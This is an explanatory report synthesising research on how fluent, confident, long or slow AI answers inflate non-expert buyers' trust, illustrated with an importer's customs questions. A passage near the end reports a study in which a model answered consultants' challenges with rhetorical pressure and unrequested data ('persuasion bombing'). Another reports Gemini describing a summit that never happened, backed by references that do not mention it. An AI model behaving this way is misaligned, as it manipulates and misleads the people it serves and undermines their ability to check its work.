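# How Fluent Answers Shape Non-Expert Buyers' Judgments of AI Capability

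## What a polished answer tells a buyer about the system that wrote it

Many people who choose AI systems for an organisation cannot check what those systems write. A clinic manager with no medical training may buy a tool that summarises medical records. The owner of an importing firm may want one that answers questions about customs duty because nobody at the firm knows customs law. A non-expert buyer is anyone who chooses, approves or pays for an AI system without being able to check its answers in the field concerned. Such buyers have to decide from the writing how far to trust the system. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, produce text that is nearly always grammatical, orderly and confident.

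People choose doctors and builders by outward signs, often because they have nothing better to go on. This is reasonable to the extent that the signs reflect the quality being judged. The buyer therefore needs to know how closely good writing correlates with correct answers, and whether a link that holds for people also holds for machines.

### Signs and judgments

Suppose the importer asks a system what duty a shipment of tiles will attract, and it answers, "The duty is 6% of the declared value, payable on entry." This sentence is fluent, meaning it reads smoothly, with correct grammar, clear order, suitable vocabulary and no hesitation. It would be just as fluent if the true rate were 16%. Confidence is how sure an answer sounds, or the degree of certainty it states. "The duty is 6%" is more confident than "probably about 6%, though the rate may have changed", and some answers give a figure,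 such as "90% sure". Polish is the quality of the presentation, such as headings, a neat table of rates and a professional tone. An answer can have some of these qualities without the others; for example, a polished report may express doubt on every page.

Two more terms describe how good a judgment is. Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If the importer feels 80% sure of each of 100 answers, and 80 of them are right, the importer is well calibrated. Discrimination is the ability to tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones, and here the importer has none, having felt equally sure of all hundred. A colleague who felt 70% sure of the 80 right answers and 40% sure of the 20 wrong ones would be worse calibrated, but would know which shipments to ask a customs broker about. (Psychologists often use the word sensitivity for discrimination,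 as does the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*.)

### Why readers take ease for truth

Part of the explanation is processing fluency, the psychologists' term for how easy a reader finds something to take in, as opposed to how smooth the text itself is. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen and asked whether each was true. Some appeared in red or blue, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the easily read statements true more often. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, whereas repeating a statement raises belief in it by roughly half a standard deviation.

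Other things that make a statement easier to process can also make it seem truer. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews an experiment in which people found an aphorism truer when it rhymed ("Birds of a feather flock together") than when it did not ("flock conjointly"). Readers seem unable to tell one source of ease from another. They probably learn from experience to treat ease as a sign of truth, and experience can undo the habit. The paper also describes a training study in which participants first saw statements they already knew to be true or false, with the false ones easy to read and the true ones hard. When they later judged unfamiliar statements, they treated difficulty as a sign of truth.

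Fluency also misleads people about how much they have learned. In 2013 the psychologist Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a short video of a lecturer giving the same explanation, either upright, facing the camera and without notes, or haltingly, hunched over notes. Students who saw the fluent delivery thought they had learned more, but they remembered about as much as the others. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues made the same comparison with a 22-minute lecture in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues later reported the finding in their title, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. A buyer who feels well informed after a clear explanation may likewise have learned less than they think.

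People often treat confidence itself as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and might say 80% where the first said 65%. As Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility*, both advisers predicted the same direction for every stock and were right in 18 cases out of 24. The students still tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, thought that adviser more knowledgeable and, in the third experiment, remembered that adviser making more correct forecasts. Price and Stone attributed this to a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right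 more often. They also allowed for another explanation, that bold forecasts are easier to tell apart. Not everyone follows the confidence heuristic. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who tend to think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

A reader can also judge a writer's knowledge by what the writer says. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) had 100 people describe pictures on subjects such as basketball and film directors, then quizzed them on the same subjects. Another 160 people read pairs of descriptions and guessed which writer had scored higher. They were right 65% of the time after reading one description per writer and 74% after reading twelve. That is a good result, since even someone who knew each writer's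 score on half of the quiz would be right only about 79% of the time.

The guessers did well because knowledgeable writers included more specific details. Writers who scored above 90% made about three times as many specific statements as those who scored below 50%. Guessers who knew little about the subject gave writers credit for details whether they were true or false. They counted a caption identifying Stephen King as the writer of *Jurassic Park* as two signs of knowledge, although Michael Crichton wrote the book. Only guessers who knew the subject marked writers down for false details. Crediting every detail worked as well as it did because only 14% of the specific statements were false. Bower and colleagues expect this method to mislead people who apply it to AI-generated text.

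### What an error costs a confident adviser

If people dropped confident sources as soon as those sources proved wrong, the confidence heuristic would do limited harm. Sometimes they do. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error cost a confident witness more credibility than an unconfident one. In one case that The Psychologist describes, two witnesses gave evidence about a car accident, and people found the confident one more credible. Then it emerged that both had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, and the unconfident witness became the more credible of the two. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued in 2008 that people presume confidence to be a valid sign until they get evidence about whether a particular source is confident only when right. (They call this quality calibration,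 though it is nearer to discrimination as defined above.)

However, people have to see that evidence. Sah and colleagues asked participants, nearly all of them students, to estimate people's weights from photographs with the help of an adviser. When participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, they rated confident but wrong advisers as the least credible. Without that feedback, they moved their estimates an average of 93% of the way toward a confident adviser's and 60% of the way toward an unconfident adviser's, regardless of whether the adviser was right. The importer usually lacks immediate feedback too. A letter from customs may reveal a wrong duty rate months later, or the error may never be discovered.

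People may keep trusting a confident manner even after accurate feedback shows that the performance was poor. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, had 444 people online choose a partner for a quiz with a cash prize. One candidate was confident and the other cautious. Some participants read the candidates' own estimates of how well they had done in a practice round, while others watched videos in which only posture and voice differed. In both groups about two thirds chose the confident candidate. All then learned that both candidates had scored below average. Of those who had read the estimates, 60% now chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of those who had seen the videos still chose the confident one. Tenney and colleagues argue that a bad score can disprove a boast but not an expansive posture, which makes no claim. Fluent prose is arguably more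 like posture, since a wrong duty rate discredits the words "I am certain" but not the good grammar around them. This is an inference, because the experiments used people and not text.

### Why the sign weakens when a model does the writing

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a sign should move a belief:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (how often the sign appears if the belief is true ÷ how often it appears if the belief is false)

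Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of competent people answer a technical question smoothly and 20% of incompetent people do. The importer is interviewing a customs consultant and gives the consultant a 50% chance of being competent, or odds of 1 to 1. A smooth answer is a useful sign here because it multiplies those odds by 80/20, or 4, which raises the probability of competence from 50% to 80%.

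Suppose a model writes smoothly in 99% of its correct answers and 97% of its wrong ones. A smooth answer then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 99/97, or about 1.02, which raises a 50% chance to about 50.5%. A halting answer is stronger evidence. It is three times as common among wrong answers, so it lowers a 50% chance to 25%. But if half the model's answers are correct, only 2% of its answers are halting.

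A smooth answer from a generally accurate model is still likely to be right. If the model is right 90% of the time, a smooth answer from it has a 90.2% chance of being right, and nearly all of that comes from the model's overall accuracy. Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' rule to make a similar point about statements people have met before. They assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, so the chance that a fluent statement is true equals the share of true statements among all those a person has met. Believing fluent statements then beats guessing as long as that share exceeds one half, and they conclude that fluency is a valid sign of truth. On their assumption, though, fluency does not help separate true statements from false ones, and a reader who relies on it is relying on the honesty and accuracy of the sources around them. Similarly, someone who accepts every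 smooth answer from a 90%-accurate model is right about nine times in ten without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Good writing was a useful sign of a person's ability partly because it took effort and knowledge. Where language models have removed the need for these, it has become a less reliable sign. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin, 2025) found that employers on the job platform Freelancer.com would pay considerably more for workers with customised applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after an AI tool for writing cover letters was introduced, the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether the employer called back fell by 52%. It fell further among experienced employers, and employers turned to workers' job histories instead. In science, *Scientific production in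 the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints along with peer-review reports and found that the use of language models had reversed the relation between complex writing and the quality of a paper.

In these cases, people put their names to a model's prose, which is not quite the buyer's situation. The cases do show that readers who have seen enough outcomes can stop relying on a sign that no longer works. A non-expert buyer has seen fewer outcomes, and the confident tone that developers' training seems to encourage does not help. The Association for Psychological Science reports that users rely on a model most when it expresses high confidence about something they are unsure of themselves.

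### Comparing models and comparing answers

Polish may still help a buyer tell which model is better. Fluency and accuracy have risen together across generations of language models. The models of the late 2010s became incoherent within a few paragraphs and got simple facts wrong, and their successors did both less often. A buyer choosing between an older and a newer model by fluency would usually have picked the more accurate one.

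This can be true even if polish barely helps a buyer tell which answers are right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an older model writes smoothly in 70% of its answers and is right in 50%, while a newer one writes smoothly in 98% and is right in 85%. Within each model, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be smooth. If the importer receives an answer that could equally well have come from either model, the chance that it is right is 67.5%. Seeing that it is smooth raises the chance to about 70%, because a smooth answer is more likely to have come from the newer model. Once the importer knows that the newer model wrote it, the chance is 85% whether or not it is smooth, because smoothness only helped identify the model.

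Polish is now much less useful even for comparing models, because buyers mostly choose among products that all write well, though clumsy writing is still a reason for suspicion. Vendors can also build different products on the same underlying model, and a tidier layout or warmer tone will then make one look more capable without changing how often it is right.

### Where the impression ends up

Buyers first use their impression of a system's competence to decide whether to buy it. This decision involves comparing systems, and polish is at least weak evidence of how they compare. Buyers then use the same impression to decide which tasks to give the system. An importer who likes its answers about duty may also let it draft supply contracts or advise on export licences. The prose will be equally smooth in all three areas, so the importer can't tell from it where the system's competence ends.

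The impression also affects the oversight level: how much of a system's output people check, how thoroughly, and whether they do so before or after it takes effect. To set that level, the buyer needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which polish does not provide. A good impression also discourages the checking that could correct it. Direct evidence from AI purchases is scarce, and the nearest comes from another part of the weight-guessing experiment, in which Sah and colleagues let participants pay one lottery ticket to find out whether the adviser's next estimate was right. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% paid at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Participants whose confident adviser was always wrong bought no more checks than those whose confident adviser was always right. Students playing for a $100 prize differ greatly from a procurement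 committee, but the cost of checking was small and they had money at stake.

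## Judging a single answer: what raises non-experts' confidence

An importer who asks an AI system about the duty on a shipment of tiles may judge the answer by its length, its tone, any reasons it gives, how quickly it appears, and the fact that a machine wrote it. Researchers have tested all of these cues, though not every study could vary one cue while keeping the rest of the answer the same. Some studies asked people whether an answer was right, while others asked only how thoughtful or confident its source seemed, which is weaker evidence about what a buyer will believe.

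### Readers' confidence and the model's own

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. When it answers a multiple-choice question with "C", a researcher can measure how much probability it gave C relative to A, B and D. This is the model's internal confidence, which users rarely see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this confidence with that of people who saw only the model's prose. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025.

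The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of questions from high-school to professional level. The third, the small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered trivia questions in a few words. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations the models gave by default.

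The researchers measured discrimination by pairing right answers with wrong ones and counting how often the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

| Model | Questions | Answers correct | Discrimination of internal confidence | Discrimination of readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
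| GPT-4o (small version) | Trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

When one GPT-3.5 answer was right and another was wrong, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about three times in four, and readers' confidence was higher for it about three times in five. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but readers got little of it from the prose.

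For calibration, they sorted the judgments into bands of similar confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of judgments in the band × gap between average confidence and share correct)

If a reader gives 20 answers a 90% chance of being right and another 20 a 60% chance, and 12 of the first group and 10 of the second are right, the reader is off by 30 percentage points on the first group and 10 on the second. The average error is 20 points, or 0.20. Readers of GPT-3.5's answers had an error of about 0.29. With all three models, the readers' error was much larger than the error of the model's internal confidence, and this difference is called the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, the gap came mostly from overconfidence, because readers often gave high probabilities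 to wrong answers.

Participants who thought they knew a subject were no better at judging answers about it. Among readers of GPT-3.5's answers, those who expected to score above 50% on a topic had a calibration error of 0.289, compared with 0.292 for the rest. Their discrimination was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, a difference too small to count as evidence of better judgment.

The size of the overestimate depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted internal confidence to range evenly from low to high, so they included many questions that were hard for the models. A reader who gave every answer an 85% chance of being right would look badly overconfident on these questions, but might be about right on the questions people ordinarily ask. Readers also mostly failed to rate right answers higher than wrong ones. The choice of questions explains this less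 easily, because a reader who overrates every answer can still rate the right ones higher.

The models are also old. Current models get most questions of this kind right, so readers who trusted them as much as the older ones would overestimate them by less. But readers might be no better at spotting the remaining errors.

### Length and explanation

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed another 179 people answers of three lengths. The long version had a full explanation, with a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5. The short version gave its reasons in as few words as possible, with a median of 34. The third gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence, in about nine words. Different participants saw different versions of the response to the same question, but the answer itself stayed the same.

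Readers were more confident in short explanations than in bare answers, and more confident again in long ones. A short explanation adds a reason to the bare answer, but lengthening it adds mostly more text. The explanations did not improve readers' discrimination, their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It was 0.57 for bare answers and 0.54 for long explanations, and the statistical analysis moderately supported there being no real difference.

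One cause may be how the models wrote the explanations. Each model chose an answer before the researchers asked it to explain that answer, so wrong answers got supporting explanations just as right ones did. Many products instead produce an answer and its justification together, but a reader still can't assume that the stated reasons led to the answer.

Readers with academic training can also favour longer answers. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three members of their own team rate answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The raters tended to reward dense answers and answers with many references, often without regard to whether the references were genuine or relevant. One marked down a clear and complete answer as too brief. Asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Google's Gemini wrote 1,551 words and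 Mistral's LeChat wrote 386. Oliveira and colleagues did not think the quality of Gemini's information matched the length of its answer.

Some of the questions concerned things that did not exist. Gemini correctly replied that there was no UNESCO Charter on AI Education but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported a problem. It also described the outcomes of a summit that never took place, citing respectable references on subjects such a summit might have covered. None of those references mentions the summit, but a reader who counts them without opening any will think well of the answer.

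The study had only three evaluators and 23 questions. It did not compare answers of different lengths with the same content, so some long answers may have scored well because they were more useful. Still, the evaluators missed errors even though they knew the study's purpose. They also disagreed. For an answer about a train journey, one gave the lowest mark for relevance because it contained no timetable, another gave a middling mark, and the third gave the highest.

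Extra detail is useful to someone willing to check it. If a long answer about tiles names a tariff code and the date of the current rate, an importer can look both up without knowing any customs law. But an importer who credits every specific detail, as Bower and colleagues' novices did, will believe a long answer more than a short one.

### Tone

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues also instructed each model to say that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the same answer. Each step down in certainty lowered readers' confidence for all three models. Price and Stone's students had likewise assumed that a confident adviser was knowledgeable, but in this experiment the researchers chose how certain the model sounded, regardless of whether the answer was right.

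The models gave reasons that matched the tone they were told to use. One question was about what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen velocity. When told to sound sure, it explained that the joined carts would move together, but when told to sound unsure, it suggested that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. A reader who didn't know physics could have found either explanation reasonable.

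Tone would be more useful if it followed the model's internal confidence. The researchers tested this with the judgments they had already collected. They kept those in which the wording happened to fit, so that "not sure" went with low internal confidence, "somewhat sure" with medium and "sure" with high. They picked the two dividing points by an optimisation procedure, and the results did not depend much on where these fell. In the judgments that remained, readers were better calibrated and discriminated better than readers of the default explanations, again for all three models. They were still generally less well calibrated than the internal confidence. No participant used a system that adjusted its wording as it went along, so this is evidence of what such a system could do and not a trial of one. (Other experiments on how to word doubt have tested different phrasings.)

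Knowing which answers to doubt did not help participants answer the questions more accurately. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose an answer after reading the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Their accuracy did not rise even when the model's wording matched its internal confidence, because most of them did not know enough to find a better answer. Similarly, the importer who rightly doubts an answer about the duty on tiles can ring a customs broker, but will still need the broker to supply the rate.

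### Speed

Most chatbots display their answers gradually, and the wait before the first word varies. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of that wait in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. They had 240 people use GPT-4o for three tasks. Some people had creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others needed advice, such as what to tell a coworker who struggled to focus while working from home. The system delayed the first word of every answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, then displayed the text at the same pace for everyone.

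People rated the answers' thoughtfulness at an average of 5.76 out of 7 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness ratings were higher after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19), but the 20-second group's ratings did not differ reliably from either. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Others suspected a poor connection or an inefficient model, especially after the longest waits.

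These are small differences between high ratings, and trust did not change reliably with the wait. People also sent about as many prompts and copied about as much text whatever the delay. NYU Tandon warns in *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* that people may trust slow systems too much, but this experiment did not show that they did. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the groups did not rate identical texts, although the same model produced all the answers.

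*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares identical texts using data from compar:IA, a French government website that shows visitors two anonymous chatbot answers side by side and asks which is better. From March 2026, when a visitor entered a question that the same model had already answered, the site sometimes reused the stored answer to save money, choosing at random when to do so. Fresh answers took a median of 4.3 seconds to appear in full, while stored ones typically took 0.3 seconds.

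Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received votes both as fresh answers and as stored ones. Leaving out ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Visitors explained these choices as if the content had changed. When a text appeared all at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The comparison of identical texts was not randomized, but the assignment of fresh or stored answers was, and comparing answers to the same prompt showed a similar penalty of about 26 points for stored answers.

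Part of the penalty came from the contrast with the other answer, which was usually still appearing on the screen. But stored answers also drew fewer thumbs-up when both answers had appeared all at once. Visitors may have taken the moving text as a sign of work, or they may have found it easier to follow at a readable pace, which would be a case of processing fluency. The data cannot separate these explanations. Among answers that appeared gradually, a longer wait did not detectably improve ratings.

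What a chatbot shows during a delay matters as well as the delay's length. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants described more trust and acceptance when an advice chatbot with an expert manner displayed its "thinking" during the pause. By contrast, *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that people in conversation with slower virtual agents found them less competent and were less willing to talk to them again. A buyer can't take a quick or slow reply as a sign of quality. A vendor can change the delay, the pace of the text and the "thinking" display without changing the answer.

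### The label "AI"

People also bring existing beliefs about machines to an answer. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on these beliefs, with 506 participants in all. The researchers preregistered each experiment, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data.

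In the first experiment, participants watched another person and a robot choose which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. They rated how confident each seemed from 0 to 100. The same rules generated both sets of choices, so the person and the robot were equally accurate and fast. Participants still rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. The gap narrowed as they watched more choices.

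The gap persisted when Colombatto and Fleming made the choices faster and more uniform, as a machine's might be (64 against 52). It also persisted when they dropped the pictures of the robot and the person and called the machine a "computer algorithm" (57 against 48). It was smaller when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger or smaller population (63 against 59). In the fifth experiment, participants chose an image and then learned what an adviser had chosen. When the adviser had chosen differently, participants changed their minds more often if the adviser was an algorithm than if it was a person.

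The other two experiments help explain why. When the task was to name the emotion on a face, people did not rate the machine as more confident overall. In the seventh experiment, participants first watched one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. The two then performed equally well, but participants still rated the one with the better record about four points more confident. People seem to infer confidence from what they already believe about ability, and they may believe machines are better at detecting patterns than at reading faces. If so, the effect could be strong for customs rates, which look like a matter of fact and calculation.

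None of the agents wrote any text, so these results concern the label, not fluency. In most of the experiments, participants judged how sure the agent was, which is different from judging whether it was right, because people can think a source is confident but wrong. The advice-taking experiment comes closest to a buyer's problem because participants acted on the algorithm's advice.

Colombatto and Fleming also found that quick choices looked more confident than slow ones, whether a person or a machine made them. Tan and colleagues' participants found quick replies less thoughtful, but these findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams asked about different qualities. A person who answers at once can seem very sure but not very careful. The tasks also differed. A pause of a second or two when choosing between two images suggests that the choice was hard, while a nine-second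 pause when a chatbot is drafting a letter to a friend can look like time spent on the letter. Tan and colleagues did not ask how confident the chatbot seemed, so a slow reply could have seemed both more thoughtful and less sure.

### Managers, specialists and people who push back

Most of the participants so far were paid volunteers judging questions that had no bearing on their work. Some research has tested managers, who are used to weighing advice. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the chipmaker Nvidia's share price. The participants first saw a chart of recent prices and privately forecast the price one month ahead (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others talked to their peers.

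Executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that ChatGPT relies on past trends and that the executives may have deferred to it as an apparent authority. Of these two, only deference concerns how the answers seemed to the executives.

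The first explanation is plausible. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models' own forecasts extend recent trends too far, are too optimistic and give ranges that are too narrow. Nvidia's price had risen sharply before the experiment, so executives who simply adopted ChatGPT's forecast would have become more optimistic and more overconfident even if it had been badly written. The experiment shows that managers can come away from a chatbot with worse judgments and more confidence in them, but not that fluent writing was the reason.

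Specialists, unlike the executives, can check an answer against what they know. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish open-source model Bielik on the exam that qualifies lawyers to sit on Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and a two-hour written part, in which candidates analyse a case and draft a judgment.

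All three models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written part. Problems with the written answers included invented material, wrong citations of legal provisions and weak argument. The systems had done fairly well when the researchers tried them on five past exams beforehand. The researchers also had language models mark the written work, and these marks often differed from the official examiners'. A buyer without legal training who had seen only the multiple-choice scores would have formed a better opinion of the systems than the examiners did. Earlier work on Brazil's bar exam had found the same gap between performance on multiple-choice questions and on legal drafting. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may well pass, but a buyer would still need a lawyer to tell whether a draft judgment was sound.

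A manager without such a specialist may try to check an answer by questioning the model. In one study, 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used a language model to help recommend strategic business decisions. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that when the consultants challenged the model's analysis, its replies defended the analysis more forcefully instead of reconsidering it, with appeals to the model's credibility, to logic and to emotion. The study calls this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that the model also flooded users with data and analyses they had not asked for.

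A challenge of this kind produces more text from the same source, and Steyvers and colleagues' readers became more confident when they had more text to read. The consultant who asks "Are you sure?" may therefore end up more convinced without having learned anything new about whether the answer is right. Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick, one of the study's authors, drew a sweeping conclusion in an interview with MIT Sloan: "The entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." (A human in the loop is a person who reviews a system's output before it takes effect.)

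The finding applies to people who check an answer by arguing with the system that wrote it, not to all human review. A consultant who goes back to the client's accounts, or an importer who looks up the official tariff, does not have to out-argue the model, because they are using evidence it did not write. A strong defence is not a sign of error either, since the model may be right, and a strong defence of a correct answer is useful.

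### From participants to buyers

Participants in these studies estimated probabilities, rated answers, voted, took advice or forecast a share price. None had to buy a system for an organisation and live with the result. The experiments varied length, stated certainty, delivery and the label on the source, which often accompany fluent writing. No experiment varied fluency itself by presenting the same right and wrong answers in both smooth and clumsy prose.

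Buyers differ from the participants in ways that could make them more careful. Steyvers and colleagues' participants received a flat $5 or $8 and, for the trivia questions, were told not to look anything up. Buyers have more at stake, more time and the freedom to consult other sources. They can also usually talk to colleagues, and talking to peers improved the executives' forecasts. But a busy manager may spend less time on a sample answer than a participant whose only task is to judge it.

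Readers' difficulty telling correct answers from incorrect ones is the result most likely to carry over to buyers. Readers did badly because they did not know the subjects and had only the model's text to go on. A non-expert buyer is in the same position until they consult another source, and higher stakes do not supply the missing knowledge. It is less certain how far length, tone or delivery would sway a buyer. Someone who knows that long answers tend to seem more convincing may be able to allow for it, but these experiments did not test whether a warning helps.

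Overrating an answer does not necessarily lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. If every system on a shortlist writes equally well, fluent answers may raise the buyer's opinion of all of them by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. The buyer might then choose the same product they would have chosen otherwise, but be more willing to buy one at all and less willing to pay for people to check its work.

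Researchers could separate these effects by giving professional software buyers two sets of answers with the same known errors, one edited to read smoothly and the other left plain. The buyers would have their usual time, colleagues and reference material, and would decide whether to buy, how much to pay and how much of the output to have someone check.

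## Judging a whole system from a few demonstrations

A vendor shows the importer an AI system answering six questions about duty, all correctly. The importer must decide whether to let the system classify new products, draft letters to customs and check suppliers' invoices, although the demonstration included none of these tasks. No demonstration can cover everything staff will ask, so buyers have to generalize from what they have seen. They can generalize badly even when they have judged every sample answer correctly.

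### Performance on the tasks people choose

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, distinguish two ways of measuring a model. The usual one fixes a set of tasks in advance and gives every model the same set:

performance on a fixed set = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of the set × 1 if the model gets it right, or 0 if not)

A buyer looks at the model first and then decides what to use it for:

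performance in use = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of the work the buyer gives this model × 1 if the model gets it right, or 0 if not)

A more capable model gets more tasks right, which raises both figures. But it may also impress the buyer enough that they give it tasks it gets wrong, which lowers the second figure.

Their example is about mathematics, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose a firm has 1,000 maths questions a month. Model A gets all the arithmetic right and nothing else. Model B gets the arithmetic and the multivariable calculus right but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before the multivariable kind.

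| Kind of question | Number per month | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 600 | Right | Right |
| Single-variable calculus | 300 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | 100 | Wrong | Right |

When tested on all 1,000 questions, model A scores 60% and model B scores 70%. But the firm tries each model before deciding how to use it. It sees A do sums and fail at calculus, so it uses A only for arithmetic. It sees B do sums and multivariable calculus, concludes that B is good at mathematics, and gives it all the questions. In use, A answers 100% of the questions it is given correctly, while B answers only 70% correctly.

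Whether the firm is worse off with B depends on the cost of errors. If a right answer saves $10 and a wrong one costs $50, A saves $6,000 a month, while B saves $7,000 but its errors cost $15,000, for a net loss of $8,000. If a wrong answer costs only $2, B saves a net $6,400, more than A. A firm that knew which questions B could answer would give it only those 700 and save $7,000. B is the better model, and the firm loses money in the first case only because it is mistaken about what B can do.

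Vafa and colleagues prove that the ranking of any two models can reverse in this way, provided that neither gets everything right or everything wrong. This holds even if one model correctly answers every question that the other does. The proof uses a hypothetical person who gives the better model only a question it gets wrong and the worse model only a question it gets right. Nobody would choose questions this way, so the proof shows only that a reversal is possible. How often it happens depends on how people actually generalize.

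### How people generalize from one answer

The human generalization function is the rule people use to infer, from answers they have seen, where else a model will succeed. To study it, Vafa and colleagues asked people on Prolific how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked for the estimate again. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen because language models did poorly on them.

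For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Seeing an answer about a television sitcom, for example, did not change how well they expected the system to do at arithmetic. When they did generalize, they did so consistently enough that BERT, a small language model, learned to predict from the text of two questions whether an estimate would change. Its predictions also suggest that people react more to errors than to successes. The average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

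Such reasoning can go wrong even between tasks that look alike. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, solved one puzzle about footballers swapping positions but failed another with almost the same wording. It also correctly answered an economics question that required a calculation, then got a simple sum wrong. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the next question right. In a small follow-up on chemistry and logic puzzles, people's confident predictions about other people's answers were correct more often than those about language models' answers.

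The researchers then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched their performance. The beliefs in this test were BERT's estimates, because the survey could not cover every pair of questions. The score counts wrong answers more heavily for a cautious user. Someone who uses a model only when at least 50% sure of its answer weighs right and wrong answers equally, and someone who insists on 99% gives a wrong answer 99 times the weight. Here are four of the eight models, with higher scores being better:

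| Model | User who must be 50% sure | User who must be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 was the best for the least cautious user and the worst for the most cautious one. The reverse was true of Alpaca, a small and weak model. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes are serious. This is probably because a strong model gets more of the sample questions right, which raises people's expectations on all questions, including those it will get wrong.

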